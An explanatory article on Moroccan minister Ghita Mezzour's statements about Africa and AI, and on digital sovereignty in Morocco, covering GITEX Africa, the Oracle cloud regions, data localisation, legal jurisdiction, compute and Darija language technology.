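# Ghita Mezzour on Africa's part in AI and on digital sovereignty

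## Who is Ghita Mezzour, and what does digital sovereignty mean?

Ghita Mezzour is a Moroccan computer scientist who was the country's minister for digital transition and administration reform from October 2021 to October 2024. During her term, the government brought the technology fair GITEX Africa to Marrakech, drew up a digital strategy to run until 2030, and reached an agreement with the American company Oracle on cloud data centres in Morocco. In all of this, it faced a problem that most African governments share, which is how much control a state can have over technology it mostly buys from abroad. This control is usually called digital sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to decide who runs the data, infrastructure and software it depends on, and under what rules.

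### Career

Mezzour was born in Rabat in 1985 and studied communication systems at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. She received a master's degree there in 2008 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2015, according to the biography in *Morocco is a hotbed of young talent*, an EPFL interview from early in her term. Sources differ on the subject of her doctorate. Latrech (2021), in *Ghita Mezzour Appointed Minister Delegate of Digital Transition In Morocco*, gives it as "Computation, Organizations and Society", while *Ms. Ghita Mezzour, Minister Delegate to the Head of Government*, a CV from the state news agency MAP, lists electrical and computer engineering. The *Profile* published by PAM, then a coalition party, mentions both.

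In 2018 Mezzour founded Data in Seconds (DASEC), a company that supplied AI software to government agencies and international organisations. In 2019 she became an associate professor at the International University of Rabat. MAP also lists a short consultancy for the World Bank and a visiting professorship at the University of Maryland.

Her research covered cyber security and employment, and Latrech reported that NATO and the American aid agency USAID had funded projects in these fields. The employment project used data to compare what Moroccan employers wanted with what Moroccan universities taught. In a security paper, *An Empirical Study of Global Malware Encounters* (2015), Mezzour, Kathleen Carley and Richard Carley used antivirus records from more than ten million computers to study why computers in some countries encounter far more malware than those in others. The rates were highest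 in Sub-Saharan African countries. In their regressions, software piracy best explained the differences, especially in combination with poverty, while a country's level of security expertise made no significant difference. The paper treats a country's exposure to malware as a result of the software its people can afford, though it is not about sovereignty.

King Mohammed VI appointed Mezzour on 7 October 2021. She told EPFL that politics had not necessarily been a goal, and that the post was another way to use engineering for social and economic development. Her term ended on 23 October 2024, when the King received a reshuffled government. Faouzi (2024) reported in *Morocco's AI Trailblazer* that day that Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni was taking over, and UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* gives the same date. Seghrouchni is also an AI researcher. She had been a professor at Sorbonne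 University and had headed AI Movement, the AI centre of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University.

Mezzour has since gone back to business. Fassi Fihri (2026), in *Ghita Mezzour : Il ne faut pas mettre toutes les vagues de licenciements*, introduced her in July 2026 as the head of DecisiveAI, and Elmarhar (2026), in *Ghita Mezzour*, called her its founder. In the July interview, which was about jobs, Mezzour warned against blaming AI for every layoff and wanted Moroccan companies to adopt it faster and train their staff in it. This is the opinion of a private businesswoman whose firm works in AI, and it does not bind the Moroccan state.

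Ghita Mezzour can be confused with Ryad Mezzour, the minister of industry, who served in the same government and kept the industry portfolio in the cabinet of October 2026.

### What a minister delegate can decide

Mezzour's full title was minister delegate to the head of government. A minister delegate is a member of the government whom the King appoints by royal decree, but whose powers are largely delegated. Under Article 90 of Morocco's 2011 constitution, the head of government holds the power to issue regulations and may delegate some of it to ministers. Mezzour reported directly to the head of government, Aziz Akhannouch. She could run her department, prepare bills and decrees in its field and speak for the government about them, but she could not make digital policy alone.

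Some of what matters most for sovereignty also lay outside the department, including cyber security, which belonged to a directorate of the defence administration. In the EPFL interview, Mezzour described results and plans of a different kind, including MoroccoTech, a programme of early 2022 to advertise the country's digital industry to investors, and a 45 per cent cut in the number of documents needed to set up a company. Morocco was producing 15,000 to 20,000 digital graduates a year, and Mezzour wanted four or five times as many. The interview mentions Africa mainly to rank Morocco in the top three for telecom networks and for IT outsourcing, and it does not discuss sovereignty.

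Ministers can disagree about how far a delegate's powers reach. In November 2026 the daily *Assabah* reported, citing unnamed sources, a quarrel in the same ministry between the new minister, Ahmed Rahhou, and Aïcha Guellaa, the minister delegate for administration reform. According to Le360's second-hand account, *Rahhou vs Guellaa*, Rahhou wanted to confine Guellaa to digitising the administration, and officials complained that he treated her as a senior civil servant under his orders. Guellaa's position is weaker than Mezzour's was, because she has a minister above her in the department.

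The portfolio has gained rank since Mezzour held it. The government that took office on 16 October 2026 has 32 members, eleven of them ministers delegate, according to Le360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*. *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) lists Rahhou as a full minister, in charge of artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform. He took over from Seghrouchni three days later, according to Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

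### GITEX Africa

Much of what Mezzour said in public about Africa and AI comes from the African edition of GITEX, a technology fair held in Marrakech every year since 2023. GITEX began in Dubai in 1981 as a computer trade show, and the Dubai World Trade Centre, which the government of Dubai owns, has since expanded it into fairs in several countries. KAOUN International, the trade centre's arm for events abroad, organises the African fair. Morocco's digital ministry is the host and patron, and works through its Digital Development Agency. Morocco provides the location, political backing and opening speeches for an event whose brand and business belong to Dubai.

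It is a commercial fair where companies rent stands, startups look for investors, and ministers from across the continent come to talk and sign agreements. A Moroccan minister speaking there addresses both African governments and foreign technology companies that might invest in Morocco, and the two audiences want to hear somewhat different things about sovereignty. The mix was not new to Mezzour, who was listed as a speaker alongside managers from IBM and Oracle at the machine-learning conference AMLD Africa in 2022.

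Mezzour was minister for the fairs of 2023 and 2024. From 2025 on, Seghrouchni gave the ministry's speeches there.

### Digital sovereignty by its parts

People use "digital sovereignty" to refer to several things, including where data are stored, who operates the servers, whose law applies, who has the computing power, and whose languages the software can handle. A state can do well on one of these and badly on another, and much of the argument about digital sovereignty comes from treating one of them as the whole.

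Storage is the easiest to check. Suppose a public hospital in Rabat keeps its patient records on servers in Casablanca. The records then have Moroccan data residency, which means only that they are stored in the country, no matter who runs the servers. If a law requires the hospital to keep them in Morocco, that requirement is called data localisation. Local storage is useful because a Moroccan judge can order the seizure of a server in Casablanca, and the hospital can still reach its records if an undersea cable breaks.

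But the data centre may be in Casablanca while the people who control the system work for a company elsewhere. This is normal with hyperscalers, companies such as Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft that run cloud data centres on a very large scale worldwide. When one of them opens a cloud region, a data centre or group of data centres serving one geographic area, the host country gains data residency, but the company keeps the power to update the service, change its price or switch it off.

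A speaker told the French Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence that access to the newest models of Anthropic, an American AI company, had been blocked at the request of the US government. The speaker concluded that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. France is a far larger customer than Morocco and has the European Union behind it, so a smaller state can hardly count on better treatment. A model whose files anyone can download is safer in this one respect, because nobody can withdraw a copy that already runs on a Moroccan server.

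Which laws apply to data depends on the company that controls them as well as where they are stored. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities, with a warrant or similar order, to demand data that a US provider controls even when the data are stored in another country. If the Rabat hospital rents its Casablanca servers from an American provider, both Moroccan and American law can apply to the records, and the provider may receive conflicting orders. A localisation law does not solve this. Encryption can help if the hospital alone holds the keys, but the hospital then cannot use many of the services that make a cloud worth paying for.

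Compute is the processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models. Without it, a university laboratory in Fez with good researchers and a good collection of recordings still cannot train a large speech model. It has to rent chips, usually abroad and in foreign currency, or use a model that somebody else has trained. Africa is very far behind in compute. In June 2025, *The New York Times* published a count by Oxford University researchers, who found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, most of them in the Northern Hemisphere. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. A widely cited estimate that year put Africa's share of all data-centre capacity below one per cent, although the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's population. Its share of AI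 compute is probably even smaller, because an ordinary data centre may contain hardly any of the chips that AI needs.

Most African users therefore rely on AI services from abroad. Khiri (2026), in *Souveraineté IA*, described Morocco's dependence on American models as a growing strategic risk. Building data centres at home only partly reduces this risk, because the chips are also imported and the country that makes or licenses them can refuse to sell them.

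Language is the part that governments can least easily buy. AI models learn from text and speech, and they do worst in "low-resource" languages, which have little digital material. One example is Darija, the Moroccan Arabic that most people in the country speak every day. It differs a good deal from the standard Arabic of newspapers, and people write it without a settled spelling, often in Latin letters. A farmer who asks a voice assistant in Darija about a subsidy may get a wrong answer, or none, from a system that handles French well. The Amazigh (Berber) languages have even less digital text. Putting a server in Casablanca doesn't solve this problem. Somebody has to collect the recordings and texts, and whoever does that decides which speakers and regions the model will work for. The new AI ministry has put this near the top of its programme. Hespress' *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي تراهن على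 توفير نماذج مغربية ومنصة سيادية* (2026) reported in November on the ministry's plan for national language models in Arabic and Amazigh and a "sovereign platform" for AI.

A hyperscaler can usually afford stronger security than a small national data centre, and at a lower price per user, so a government that insists on running everything itself may end up with records that are easier to steal. Digital sovereignty also gives control to the state, not to the people whose data are at stake. A government that runs the servers can read what is on them, so citizens have reason to care about data-protection law and independent courts as much as about where the servers are. For a country of Morocco's size, the realistic aim is to keep the most sensitive data and systems under its own control and to be able to change supplier for the rest, rather than to become self-sufficient.

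## What did Mezzour say about Africa's place in AI?

Mezzour argued that Africa should become an AI power because its growing young population will need jobs. She made the argument in only a few sentences, in a speech at the opening of the second GITEX Africa on 29 May 2024. Apart from a statement on Oracle's data centres, her other recorded remarks deal with digital technology in general, or with Morocco. No full transcript of any of these speeches seems to be public, and newspapers do not appear to have reported any answer she gave on AI in parliament.

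### Speeches before 2024

In November 2022, a year into the job, Mezzour opened the African edition of Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference that began at EPFL. It was held at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Benguerir. The university counted more than 2,000 participants, most of them online, for talks on AI in health care, education and the environment. The programme listed Mezzour in the same track as Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped found modern AI, and Lucilla Sioli, the European Commission's director for AI.

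This was probably the most expert audience on AI that Mezzour addressed as minister, but the university's account, *AMLD Africa* (Sahnouni, 2022), does not quote her. It quotes other people from the first day, including the university's president, Hicham El Habti, who said that AI could turn weather data into advice on a farmer's phone and help to digitise Darija.

Mezzour also spoke at the opening of the first GITEX Africa on 31 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The only surviving sentence of the speech, quoted in the Government of Uganda's *Global Digital Summit* (2023), calls the fair "a historic event" and the largest of its kind on the continent. The organisers' release, GITEX (2023), lists Mezzour among the speakers but quotes Akhannouch, who named AI as a promising sector alongside cyber security and data protection.

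Other guests at that fair had linked Africa's youth to technology a year before Mezzour did. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, said that the growth of the world technology market was a golden chance for a continent with so many young people. Babajide Sanwo-Olu, the governor of Lagos, predicted that within a few years Africa would supply most of the professionals the global IT industry needs. A.Moneim (2023) reported both remarks in *Single digital market crucial for Africa to navigate economic challenges*.

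In October 2023 Mezzour gave a lecture at EPFL on Morocco's digital potential. According to EPFL's summary, Morocco wants to train its youth in the latest technologies and to produce and export digital solutions. The summary does not mention the rest of Africa.

### The argument of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, two weeks before the second fair, Mezzour held a press conference with the organisers. TechAfrica News' *GITEX AFRICA 2024 to Propel AI-Driven Digital Transformation in Morocco* (2024) printed a statement in which Mezzour cited the King's instructions to make the most of what digital technology offers African countries. Mezzour expected the fair to strengthen Morocco as a "regional digital hub" and to bring in investment and jobs. The statement does not mention AI. The page prints each speaker's name below the quotation, so the text after Mezzour's name, which mentions AI, is by Sidi Mohammed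 Drissi Melyani, head of the Digital Development Agency.

Mezzour was more specific about who would benefit when speaking to a reporter the same day. *Ghita Mezzour: Gitex Africa Shows Morocco's Rise as Trusted Digital Hub* (Zouiten, 2024) reported that Mezzour expected 1,500 exhibitors, up from 900, and hoped for new jobs for Moroccan youth. Mezzour also said the fair would strengthen Morocco's position "as a contributor to the development of Africa". These remarks put Morocco at the centre of the plan, with the continent benefiting from its success.

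In her speech of 29 May, Mezzour put Africa first. The audience included Akhannouch, ministers from other African countries, a senior official from Dubai, and Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, an alliance of African states for digital policy. allAfrica (2024) carried the organisers' release, which has the fullest wording of the speech. Mezzour began with the start-ups that had appeared in Morocco and elsewhere in Africa over the past year, then invited the audience to imagine how their economies and lives would look in a few years. She said that Africa's population would double by 2050, that half of all Africans would then be under 25, and that sustaining Africa's growth "as a technology and AI powerhouse" was therefore key to industry, growth and jobs.

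In the quoted passage, Mezzour does not explain how AI would create the jobs. African companies could hire people to build and sell AI, or farms, factories and hospitals that use AI could produce more and then hire more people. Mezzour's words fit both possibilities, but governments would need to do different things for each.

7News (2024) printed the same passage in slightly different English, with "supporting" in place of "sustaining". "Sustaining" implies that Africa is already on its way to becoming an AI power, while "supporting" implies only that it needs help to get there. "Supporting" fits the facts better, given how little computing power Africa has. It is unclear from either text which language Mezzour was speaking, so any finer distinctions based on the exact words would be unreliable.

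### After the fair, and in Dubai

After the fair, Mezzour told the news agency MAP what it had achieved. *Moroccan Minister Applauds Success of GITEX Africa 2024* (Daoudi, 2024) reports that the ministry paid the participation fees of 200 Moroccan start-ups. It also signed an agreement to train 15,000 young people in digital skills and to expand JobInTech, an intensive course that prepares young Moroccans for work. Mezzour described talks with several African ministers as part of Morocco's commitment to South-South cooperation, meaning cooperation among developing countries.

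The training agreement is the most concrete answer in Mezzour's public remarks to how young people would get the jobs. The speech was about Africa as a whole, but the agreement covers only young people in Morocco, the only country for which the ministry had money and authority.

Mezzour last appeared at a technology fair as minister in October 2024, at GITEX Global in Dubai, and was out of office by 23 October. On 14 October she told a session on Morocco's digital sector that the country had "a young and skilled workforce" and that the government offered attractive incentives to investors (Barlaman Today, *Morocco Shines as Digital Hub for International Investors During GITEX Global Dubai*, 2024). The next day she presented the Digital 2030 strategy to Google Cloud's regional director, Abdul Rahman Al Thehaiban, and discussed working together on digital products for the Moroccan market (Barlaman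 Today, *Morocco's Digital Transition Minister Meets with Google Cloud to Strengthen Cooperation*, 2024). She also met Helal Saeed Almarri, who heads Dubai's economy and tourism department, to prepare the 2025 fair in Marrakech (Barlaman Today, 2024).

Mezzour had presented young people in Marrakech as a reason why Africa needs its own AI industry, and in Dubai as a reason for foreign companies to come to Morocco. These arguments are compatible, because a foreign company can employ and train people who later start their own companies. But a country that attracts Google with skilled staff and incentives gets jobs first and control over the technology later, if at all. None of the reports from Dubai mentions Mezzour setting conditions on who would own or run what the investors built.

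### Akhannouch's line and the $1.2 trillion

Two claims from the 2024 fair are easily misattributed to Mezzour. The first, that Africa should be both a consumer and a producer of digital technology, came from Akhannouch's opening speech. Both the organisers' release and *GITEX Africa Debuts in Marrakech, Promoting Tech Innovation and Continental Digital Leap* (Kasraoui, 2024) attribute it to him. Akhannouch was speaking of digital technology in general, and his main theme was trade between African countries, which he said poor infrastructure and complicated paperwork were holding back. Mezzour's "AI powerhouse" claim is similar, but it is about AI and she based it on demographics.

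The second is that AI will add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 and raise its GDP by 5.6 per cent. The organisers' publicity credited this estimate to "tech leaders", and *GITEX Africa 2024 Explores AI's Transformative Impact on Continent's National Economies* (Faouzi, 2024) credited it to experts at the summit. The two numbers are inconsistent, because $1.2 trillion is 5.6 per cent of about $21 trillion, and Africa produces about $3 trillion a year. They probably come from *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 report by the accounting firm PwC, which gives them for Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets combined. The estimate therefore does not support Mezzour's argument, and she does not seem to have used it.

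### Are the population figures right?

Mezzour's figure for Africa's population growth, a doubling by 2050, is too high counting from the year of her speech. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN estimated Africa's population at about 1.5 billion and projected about 2.5 billion for 2050, an increase of a little over 60 per cent. The projected population for 2050 is double that of about 2016. Her other figure, that half of Africans will be under 25 in 2050, is close to the UN's projection.

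But that half is a smaller share than today's, when about three in five Africans are under 25, so the continent is slowly getting older. On these rounded figures, the number of Africans under 25 will grow from about 0.9 billion to 1.25 billion, while the number aged 25 and over will roughly double, from about 0.6 billion to 1.25 billion. These adults are the people who most need work, so Mezzour's conclusion that Africa will need a great many jobs still holds despite this correction.

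Morocco has little of this growth. Its 2024 census counted 36.8 million people, and women were having slightly fewer than two children on average, too few to keep a population growing for long. The pressure Mezzour described is mostly south of the Sahara, in countries where she, as a Moroccan minister, had no power to create jobs.

### Would AI supply the jobs?

A young population needs jobs, but that doesn't mean AI will provide them. Many African officials hope it will. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated July 2024, two months after Mezzour's speech, promises new industries and "high-value jobs". At the first GITEX Africa, a speaker quoted by Channelwise said AI was already creating jobs on the continent because companies were hiring experts to develop and run AI products.

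Such jobs exist, but they are few compared with the number of people looking for work. The African Development Bank has long put the number of young Africans who enter the labour market at 10 to 12 million a year, against about three million new formal jobs. Morocco's plan for its whole digital economy, including AI, is to create 240,000 jobs by 2030, according to Mellouk in *L'IA, nouveau moteur de croissance*. If every African country matched this in proportion to its population, the continent would gain nearly ten million digital jobs by then, roughly enough for one year's new workers.

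AI companies also use workers in Africa to label data and correct models' answers. This work requires less training than engineering and can employ more people, but it is often badly paid and insecure. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers were earning less than two dollars an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Jobs like these do little for industrialisation, because a foreign company owns the model and keeps most of the profit.

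AI also threatens some of the office work that African countries have attracted. Chatbots can answer many of the routine questions that call-centre staff handle. Morocco has reason to worry, since outsourcing is one of the industries Mezzour cited when promoting the country. Jobs in its technology companies may be at risk too. An article in TelQuel Impact's *Spécial Gitex Africa 2025* (2025) linked staff cuts at Dell's Moroccan business to the company's worldwide shift towards AI.

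Mezzour's argument is more convincing if the jobs come indirectly. A clinic that can read more X-rays, or a farm cooperative that loses less of its crop, may grow and hire people who never work on AI. This could reach far more workers than an AI industry would, but it depends on cheap internet access and on models that work in local conditions. Ecofin Agency's *Celina Lee on Africa's Path to Efficient and Relevant AI Solutions* (2025) names expensive connections, scarce computing power and a shortage of good local data as the main obstacles. It also describes how scarcity has led African developers to build small, efficient systems that can compete with foreign ones. This suggests that a government can help its young people without the largest models, as long as ordinary businesses can afford AI and have staff who can use it. Mezzour recommended something close to this to Moroccan companies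 as a businesswoman in 2026.

### Opportunity without risk

All of Mezzour's recorded remarks on Africa and AI are about opportunity. Mezzour does not mention bias, misuse or loss of control over AI systems. Nor does Mezzour explicitly warn that Africa might be left behind, although the May 2024 speech may imply it. With a research career in cyber security, Mezzour certainly knew about misuse, but the opening of a trade fair is a poor occasion to raise it. Because so few remarks are on record, the lack of any mention of risk is weak evidence of what Mezzour thought.

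Others spoke more openly about Africa falling behind. Mentari (2024) reported in *Gitex Africa 2024* that a consultant at the same fair recalled that Africa had "missed the industrial revolution". A few days later Chakib Benmoussa, the education minister in Mezzour's government, told a forum in Rabat that the continent could not remain a spectator of AI, according to Assahifa's *High-Level Forum in Morocco*. In 2025 the head of Nigeria's IT agency gave a similar warning and added that Africa would have to invest in people and infrastructure to benefit, according to Tech Digest's *GITEX 2025* (2025).

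The Moroccan government spoke more about danger after Mezzour left. At the opening of the 2025 fair, Seghrouchni mentioned the risks of "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks on their own, Express TV reported. In a video message, Akhannouch called for AI that respects human rights and warned about cyber security, according to MCG24's *Aziz Akhannouch*. APAnews' *Marrakech becomes Africa's tech hub as 3rd GITEX Africa opens* attributes the minister's remarks at the fair to a "Ghita Mezzour Seghrouchni", but the minister by then was Seghrouchni, who had held the post for nearly six months.

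## Did Morocco gain control over its data, computing and language technology?

Since February 2026, organisations in Morocco have been able to use a hyperscaler's cloud without sending their data abroad. This is the clearest result of the policies of Mezzour's term, but Oracle owns the cloud and decides how it runs. A university in Abu Dhabi developed the best-known language model for Darija, and Mezzour's ministry seems to have had no part in it.

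### The Oracle agreement

On 29 May 2024, the first day of the second GITEX Africa, Mezzour announced a partnership with Oracle's research and development branch. Benamara (2024), in *Gitex Africa 2024 Dailies*, put its value at more than a billion dirhams, or about $100 million. The next day Oracle said it would open two cloud regions, in Casablanca and in Settat, a town about an hour's drive south. Mezzour signed the memorandum of understanding with Mohcine Jazouli, the minister delegate for investment, Ali Seddiki, the head of the investment agency AMDIE, and managers from Oracle.

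A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court. The text of this one does not seem to be public. Oracle (2024) named the two sites and listed the services, including generative AI and computing for AI, but gave no opening date or sum of money and did not mention what Morocco offered in return. Its vice president Richard Smith said the regions would be the foundation for modernising the government's public services, so Oracle evidently expected the state to become a customer.

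In the same announcement, Mezzour said the cloud regions would speed up digital transformation and make Morocco "a unique player in the region". She expected "an even more dynamic development of skills, and growth opportunities". She did not mention sovereignty in her statement. Oracle, in its own part of the text, claimed that customers would "achieve AI sovereignty" and argued that they would have more control over where their data and computing are located. Press offices often draft such quotations, so the wording may not be Mezzour's, but this is her only known statement on the cloud regions.

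The research centre was a separate promise. Earlier that month Oracle had said it would add 1,000 IT workers to its research and development in Morocco, according to ITWeb Africa's *Oracle to open two public cloud regions in Morocco* (2024). Akhannouch and Seghrouchni opened the centre in Casablanca in June 2025. Oracle (2025) still described the 1,000 jobs as planned when it announced the opening, so it is unclear how many people worked there by then. It also said that 94 per cent of eligible interns had received full-time job offers the year before. A second centre, in Agadir, followed in June 2026.

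The Casablanca cloud region became available on 20 February 2026, according to Oracle's release note *New Region in Casablanca, Morroco* (2026). This was less than 21 months after the memorandum. Oracle held back the public announcement until April, when *Oracle Launches its First Hyperscaler Public Cloud in Morocco* (Afeznaoui, 2026) reported that the region was the first of its kind in North Africa.

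The Settat region was not open by then. On 30 June 2026 Oracle (2026) still described it as "planned". A July press digest, Le 360's *Souveraineté numérique*, refers to a second region as existing. Oracle's own statement is the better evidence, though, and no announcement of an opening seems to have followed. One of the two promised regions was therefore running by late 2026. Le Matin's *Cloud, IA et R&D* (2026) reported that on 19 November the new minister, Ahmed Rahhou, received an Oracle delegation led by Andres Garcia, the company's vice president for cloud in Africa.

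Oracle's Casablanca region has a single "availability domain", Oracle's term for a group of data centres that can fail together. A customer that wants a second copy of its data outside that group has to use another Oracle region, and until Settat opens, the nearest ones are in Spain and France.

### A hospital's records in Settat

If a public hospital moved its patient records to the Settat region once it opened, the records would be in Morocco, which would probably satisfy the law. Morocco has required organisations to host sensitive data on its territory since 2021, according to Le 360's *Data centers au Maroc*, an article about a market study by the research firm BMI. The hospital could hardly have put the same records in Oracle's Madrid region.

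The hospital still has to check where copies of its records go. Oracle promises that its Moroccan cloud can keep both storage and processing inside the country, according to the launch text that Onyeagoro (2026) reproduced in *Oracle Launches New Cloud Region in Casablanca*. But patient data leaves Morocco if the hospital keeps a backup of it in Madrid or sends it to a support engineer abroad.

Several parties would operate the system. In Casablanca the host is N+ONE Datacenters, a Moroccan company, and Settat might work the same way. A host typically provides the building, power, cooling and guards, while Oracle runs the cloud software. Le 360 reports that Moroccan staff handle the day-to-day operation. This supports employment and local expertise, but a Moroccan engineer at Oracle follows Oracle's instructions. The hospital controls only its own part of the system, such as which doctors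 can open which files.

A Moroccan judge can order the hospital to hand over a record, and also has authority over the host and Oracle's local business. American authorities can also demand the record from Oracle under the CLOUD Act, usually in a criminal case. Oracle could ask an American court to cancel an order that would make it break Moroccan law, but the act has a special procedure for this only for countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Morocco does not appear to have one, so Oracle would have to rely on the court's general willingness to consider foreign law. An American order for a patient's file in Settat is unlikely, but Morocco cannot rule it out.

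Server location does not determine who holds the encryption keys. Cloud companies normally encrypt stored data and manage the keys. Oracle also lets customers manage their own keys, and sells an option that keeps them on equipment outside its cloud. With this option Oracle could hand over only unreadable files, although most software has to decrypt a record before it can search or analyse it. The hospital would also need staff to look after the keys at all hours, because without the keys it would lose access to its own records.

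The location also does not determine who may train an AI model on the records. Morocco's 2009 data-protection law, Law 09-08, treats health data as sensitive, and using them generally requires permission from the national data-protection commission, the CNDP. The hospital's contract should bar Oracle from training on the records. The hospital and the commission would then have to decide whether anyone else may, such as a university that wants to build a model for reading X-rays. A cloud region in Settat with enough AI chips would help the university because the images would not have to leave the country.

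If it has the money and staff, the hospital can therefore use its contract and its own technical choices to settle how backups, keys and training are handled. It would have to choose another supplier to avoid a cloud run by Oracle, which is subject to American law.

### The dispute over local storage

African governments often treat data localisation as digital sovereignty, which Soulé (2024) calls a common misinterpretation in *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI. The brief appeared in June 2024, only weeks after the Oracle memorandum, but does not discuss it. One of its main examples is Senegal, which moved government data from servers abroad to a new data centre at home. The head of Senegal's digital agency said the centre would "definitively resolve" the question of sovereignty, although Huawei, a Chinese company, had built it and a Chinese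 loan had paid for it.

Soulé compares this with the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China also built. In 2018 journalists at *Le Monde* reported that confidential data from the building went to Shanghai every night, which China denied. If the report is right, storing the data locally did not keep it confidential. The same technical risk exists with any supplier that has access to the system, but an allegation of spying involving a Chinese supplier is not evidence that Oracle would do the same.

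Soulé still recommends localisation for sensitive government data such as electoral records, as long as the country also builds up its own expertise and data-protection rules. Soulé also questions who benefits from the new data centres. Only the largest investors can easily cope with Africa's unreliable power and connections, so foreign companies may end up owning most of the infrastructure that governments build their policies around.

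Gagliardone (2024), in *Lock-out, lock-in, and networked sovereignty*, distinguishes "lock-out" sovereignty, which means keeping unwanted content out of a country, as a censor does with a firewall, from "lock-in" sovereignty, which concerns who can access and use the data a country produces. The second kind is the one that matters for AI. By this standard, Morocco gains little if the hospital's records are stored in Settat but no Moroccan researcher can work with them.

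Gagliardone thinks that countries other than the United States and China have practically no chance of an independent role in the most advanced AI. They can still use their own data to adapt open models or to build small ones for particular tasks. His example is Taide, a model that a Taiwanese government council released in April 2024. It is a version of Meta's open model Llama adapted to Taiwanese news and government reports, partly so that people in Taiwan do not have to depend on Chinese chatbots. Taiwan had a clear purpose for its data, and Gagliardone warns that collecting large amounts of data in the vague hope of making money may achieve little.

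Mezzour's statement suggests one reply to these objections, that a country with little capital and no AI chips of its own gains more from a hyperscaler than from waiting. Morocco's other projects support the point about speed. A planned 20-megawatt AI data centre near Casablanca was only in early design in October 2026, according to *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca* (Daoudi, 2026). Le 360, citing the BMI study, reported that another data centre near the city, valued at $1.2 billion, had to arrange its own renewable electricity from the Emirati company TAQA because of grid constraints.

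BMI counted 14 data centres in Morocco in the second quarter of 2026, with 140 megawatts under construction and 400 more planned. Its figure of 1.5 megawatts in service looks too low for that many sites. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, most of the capacity has yet to be built.

The argument from legal compliance is also strong. Banks, ministries and hospitals that must keep sensitive data in Morocco could not use a foreign cloud for that data until a provider built one there. The law probably helped to bring Oracle in, since the company had to come to Morocco to win these customers. To that extent, localisation gave the state some bargaining power, though not control.

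The argument from skills is less convincing when applied to sovereignty. Oracle's staff in Casablanca develop cloud and AI products for customers worldwide, but Oracle owns the products. Morocco gains control only if enough of these engineers later start companies or work for Moroccan ones, and it is too early to know whether they will.

The agreement is therefore easier to defend as economic policy, which is how Mezzour presented it, than as a step towards sovereignty. Its main long-term risk is that public bodies build their systems around Oracle's databases and find it too expensive to leave. This is usually called vendor lock-in and is unrelated to Gagliardone's "lock-in". The state can limit this risk by insisting on contracts that let a ministry take its data out in standard formats, and by keeping Moroccan suppliers in business. One of these suppliers is the telecom operator inwi,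 which has nine data centres and sells what it calls a sovereign cloud, according to Le 360's *Cloud souverain, cybersécurité… comment inwi héberge et protège les données*.

### Digital Morocco 2030 and sovereign infrastructure

Digital Morocco 2030, the national strategy that Mezzour's department prepared, came out in September 2024, a few weeks before she left office. Benamara reported that Akhannouch had outlined its two aims in Marrakech that May: to put public services online, and to help companies develop Moroccan digital products and create jobs. Training, cloud services and faster networks are meant to support these aims. The strategy treats digital technology mainly as a matter of services and growth, much as Mezzour did in her remarks on Oracle.

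In an interview with the magazine Challenge in spring 2026, Seghrouchni said that 22 per cent of the Moroccan administration's nearly 3,000 procedures were fully digital, 16 per cent were partly digital and 62 per cent were not digital at all. The state was still far from its first aim. This has one advantage for sovereignty, because the government can still decide where to keep the records from most of these procedures before they go online.

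Seghrouchni talked about sovereignty much more than Mezzour had. She said the central question was control of data, infrastructure, models and skills, and her programme, "AI Made in Morocco", was meant to build these in the country. It includes the Jazari Institutes, a network of AI centres planned for all twelve regions. Its coordinating body, Jazari Root, started work in January 2026. Seghrouchni also named a "sovereign hybrid cloud" as a shared basis for public services. A hybrid cloud combines an organisation's own servers with rented ones, so a ministry could keep identity records on state machines and put a tourism website on a commercial cloud. The interview does not give the size of this cloud or the systems that already use it.

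The ministry also set up a joint laboratory with Mistral AI, a French company, to develop and test models. Seghrouchni wanted open-weight models, whose files users can download, because Morocco can run them locally, inspect them and avoid dependence on one supplier. Local use and supplier independence are sound reasons, but inspection is only partly possible because a model's files do not reveal what data the company trained it on.

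Decree 2-24-921 and a set of standards published in 2025 tightened the security requirements for cloud companies that serve organisations of vital importance, according to Le 360. These rules may do more for sovereignty than another data centre, because they let the state set conditions for both foreign and Moroccan suppliers. In July 2026 the ministry signed a memorandum on digital infrastructure, cloud and AI with Vertiv, an American maker of power and cooling equipment, according to the government portal Maroc.ma. Sovereign data centres will therefore probably contain a good deal of foreign technology too.

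Mohammed VI Polytechnic University has taken a more independent route with Azul Cloud, which its College of Computing developed and opened for testing in June 2026. Le 360 reports that the platform's designers think keeping servers in Morocco is not enough and want to design the system to avoid lasting dependence on foreign companies. The test version cannot yet replace Oracle for a hospital, but it gives Moroccan engineers experience building a cloud as well as using one.

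Rahhou has continued with both approaches. On 19 November 2026 he received Oracle and also met Ryad Mezzour, the industry minister, and Charafat Afilal, the energy minister, to discuss a national system of data centres. The news site Alyaoum24 reported that the government saw such centres as a pillar of digital sovereignty. The meeting produced no published targets, but including the energy minister was sensible, given how much trouble electricity supply has already caused.

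### Where Darija technology came from

Mezzour does not seem to have said anything in public about AI in Darija or the Amazigh languages, and there is no sign that her ministry funded the main Darija datasets or models. Volunteers and foreign institutions did most of the early work.

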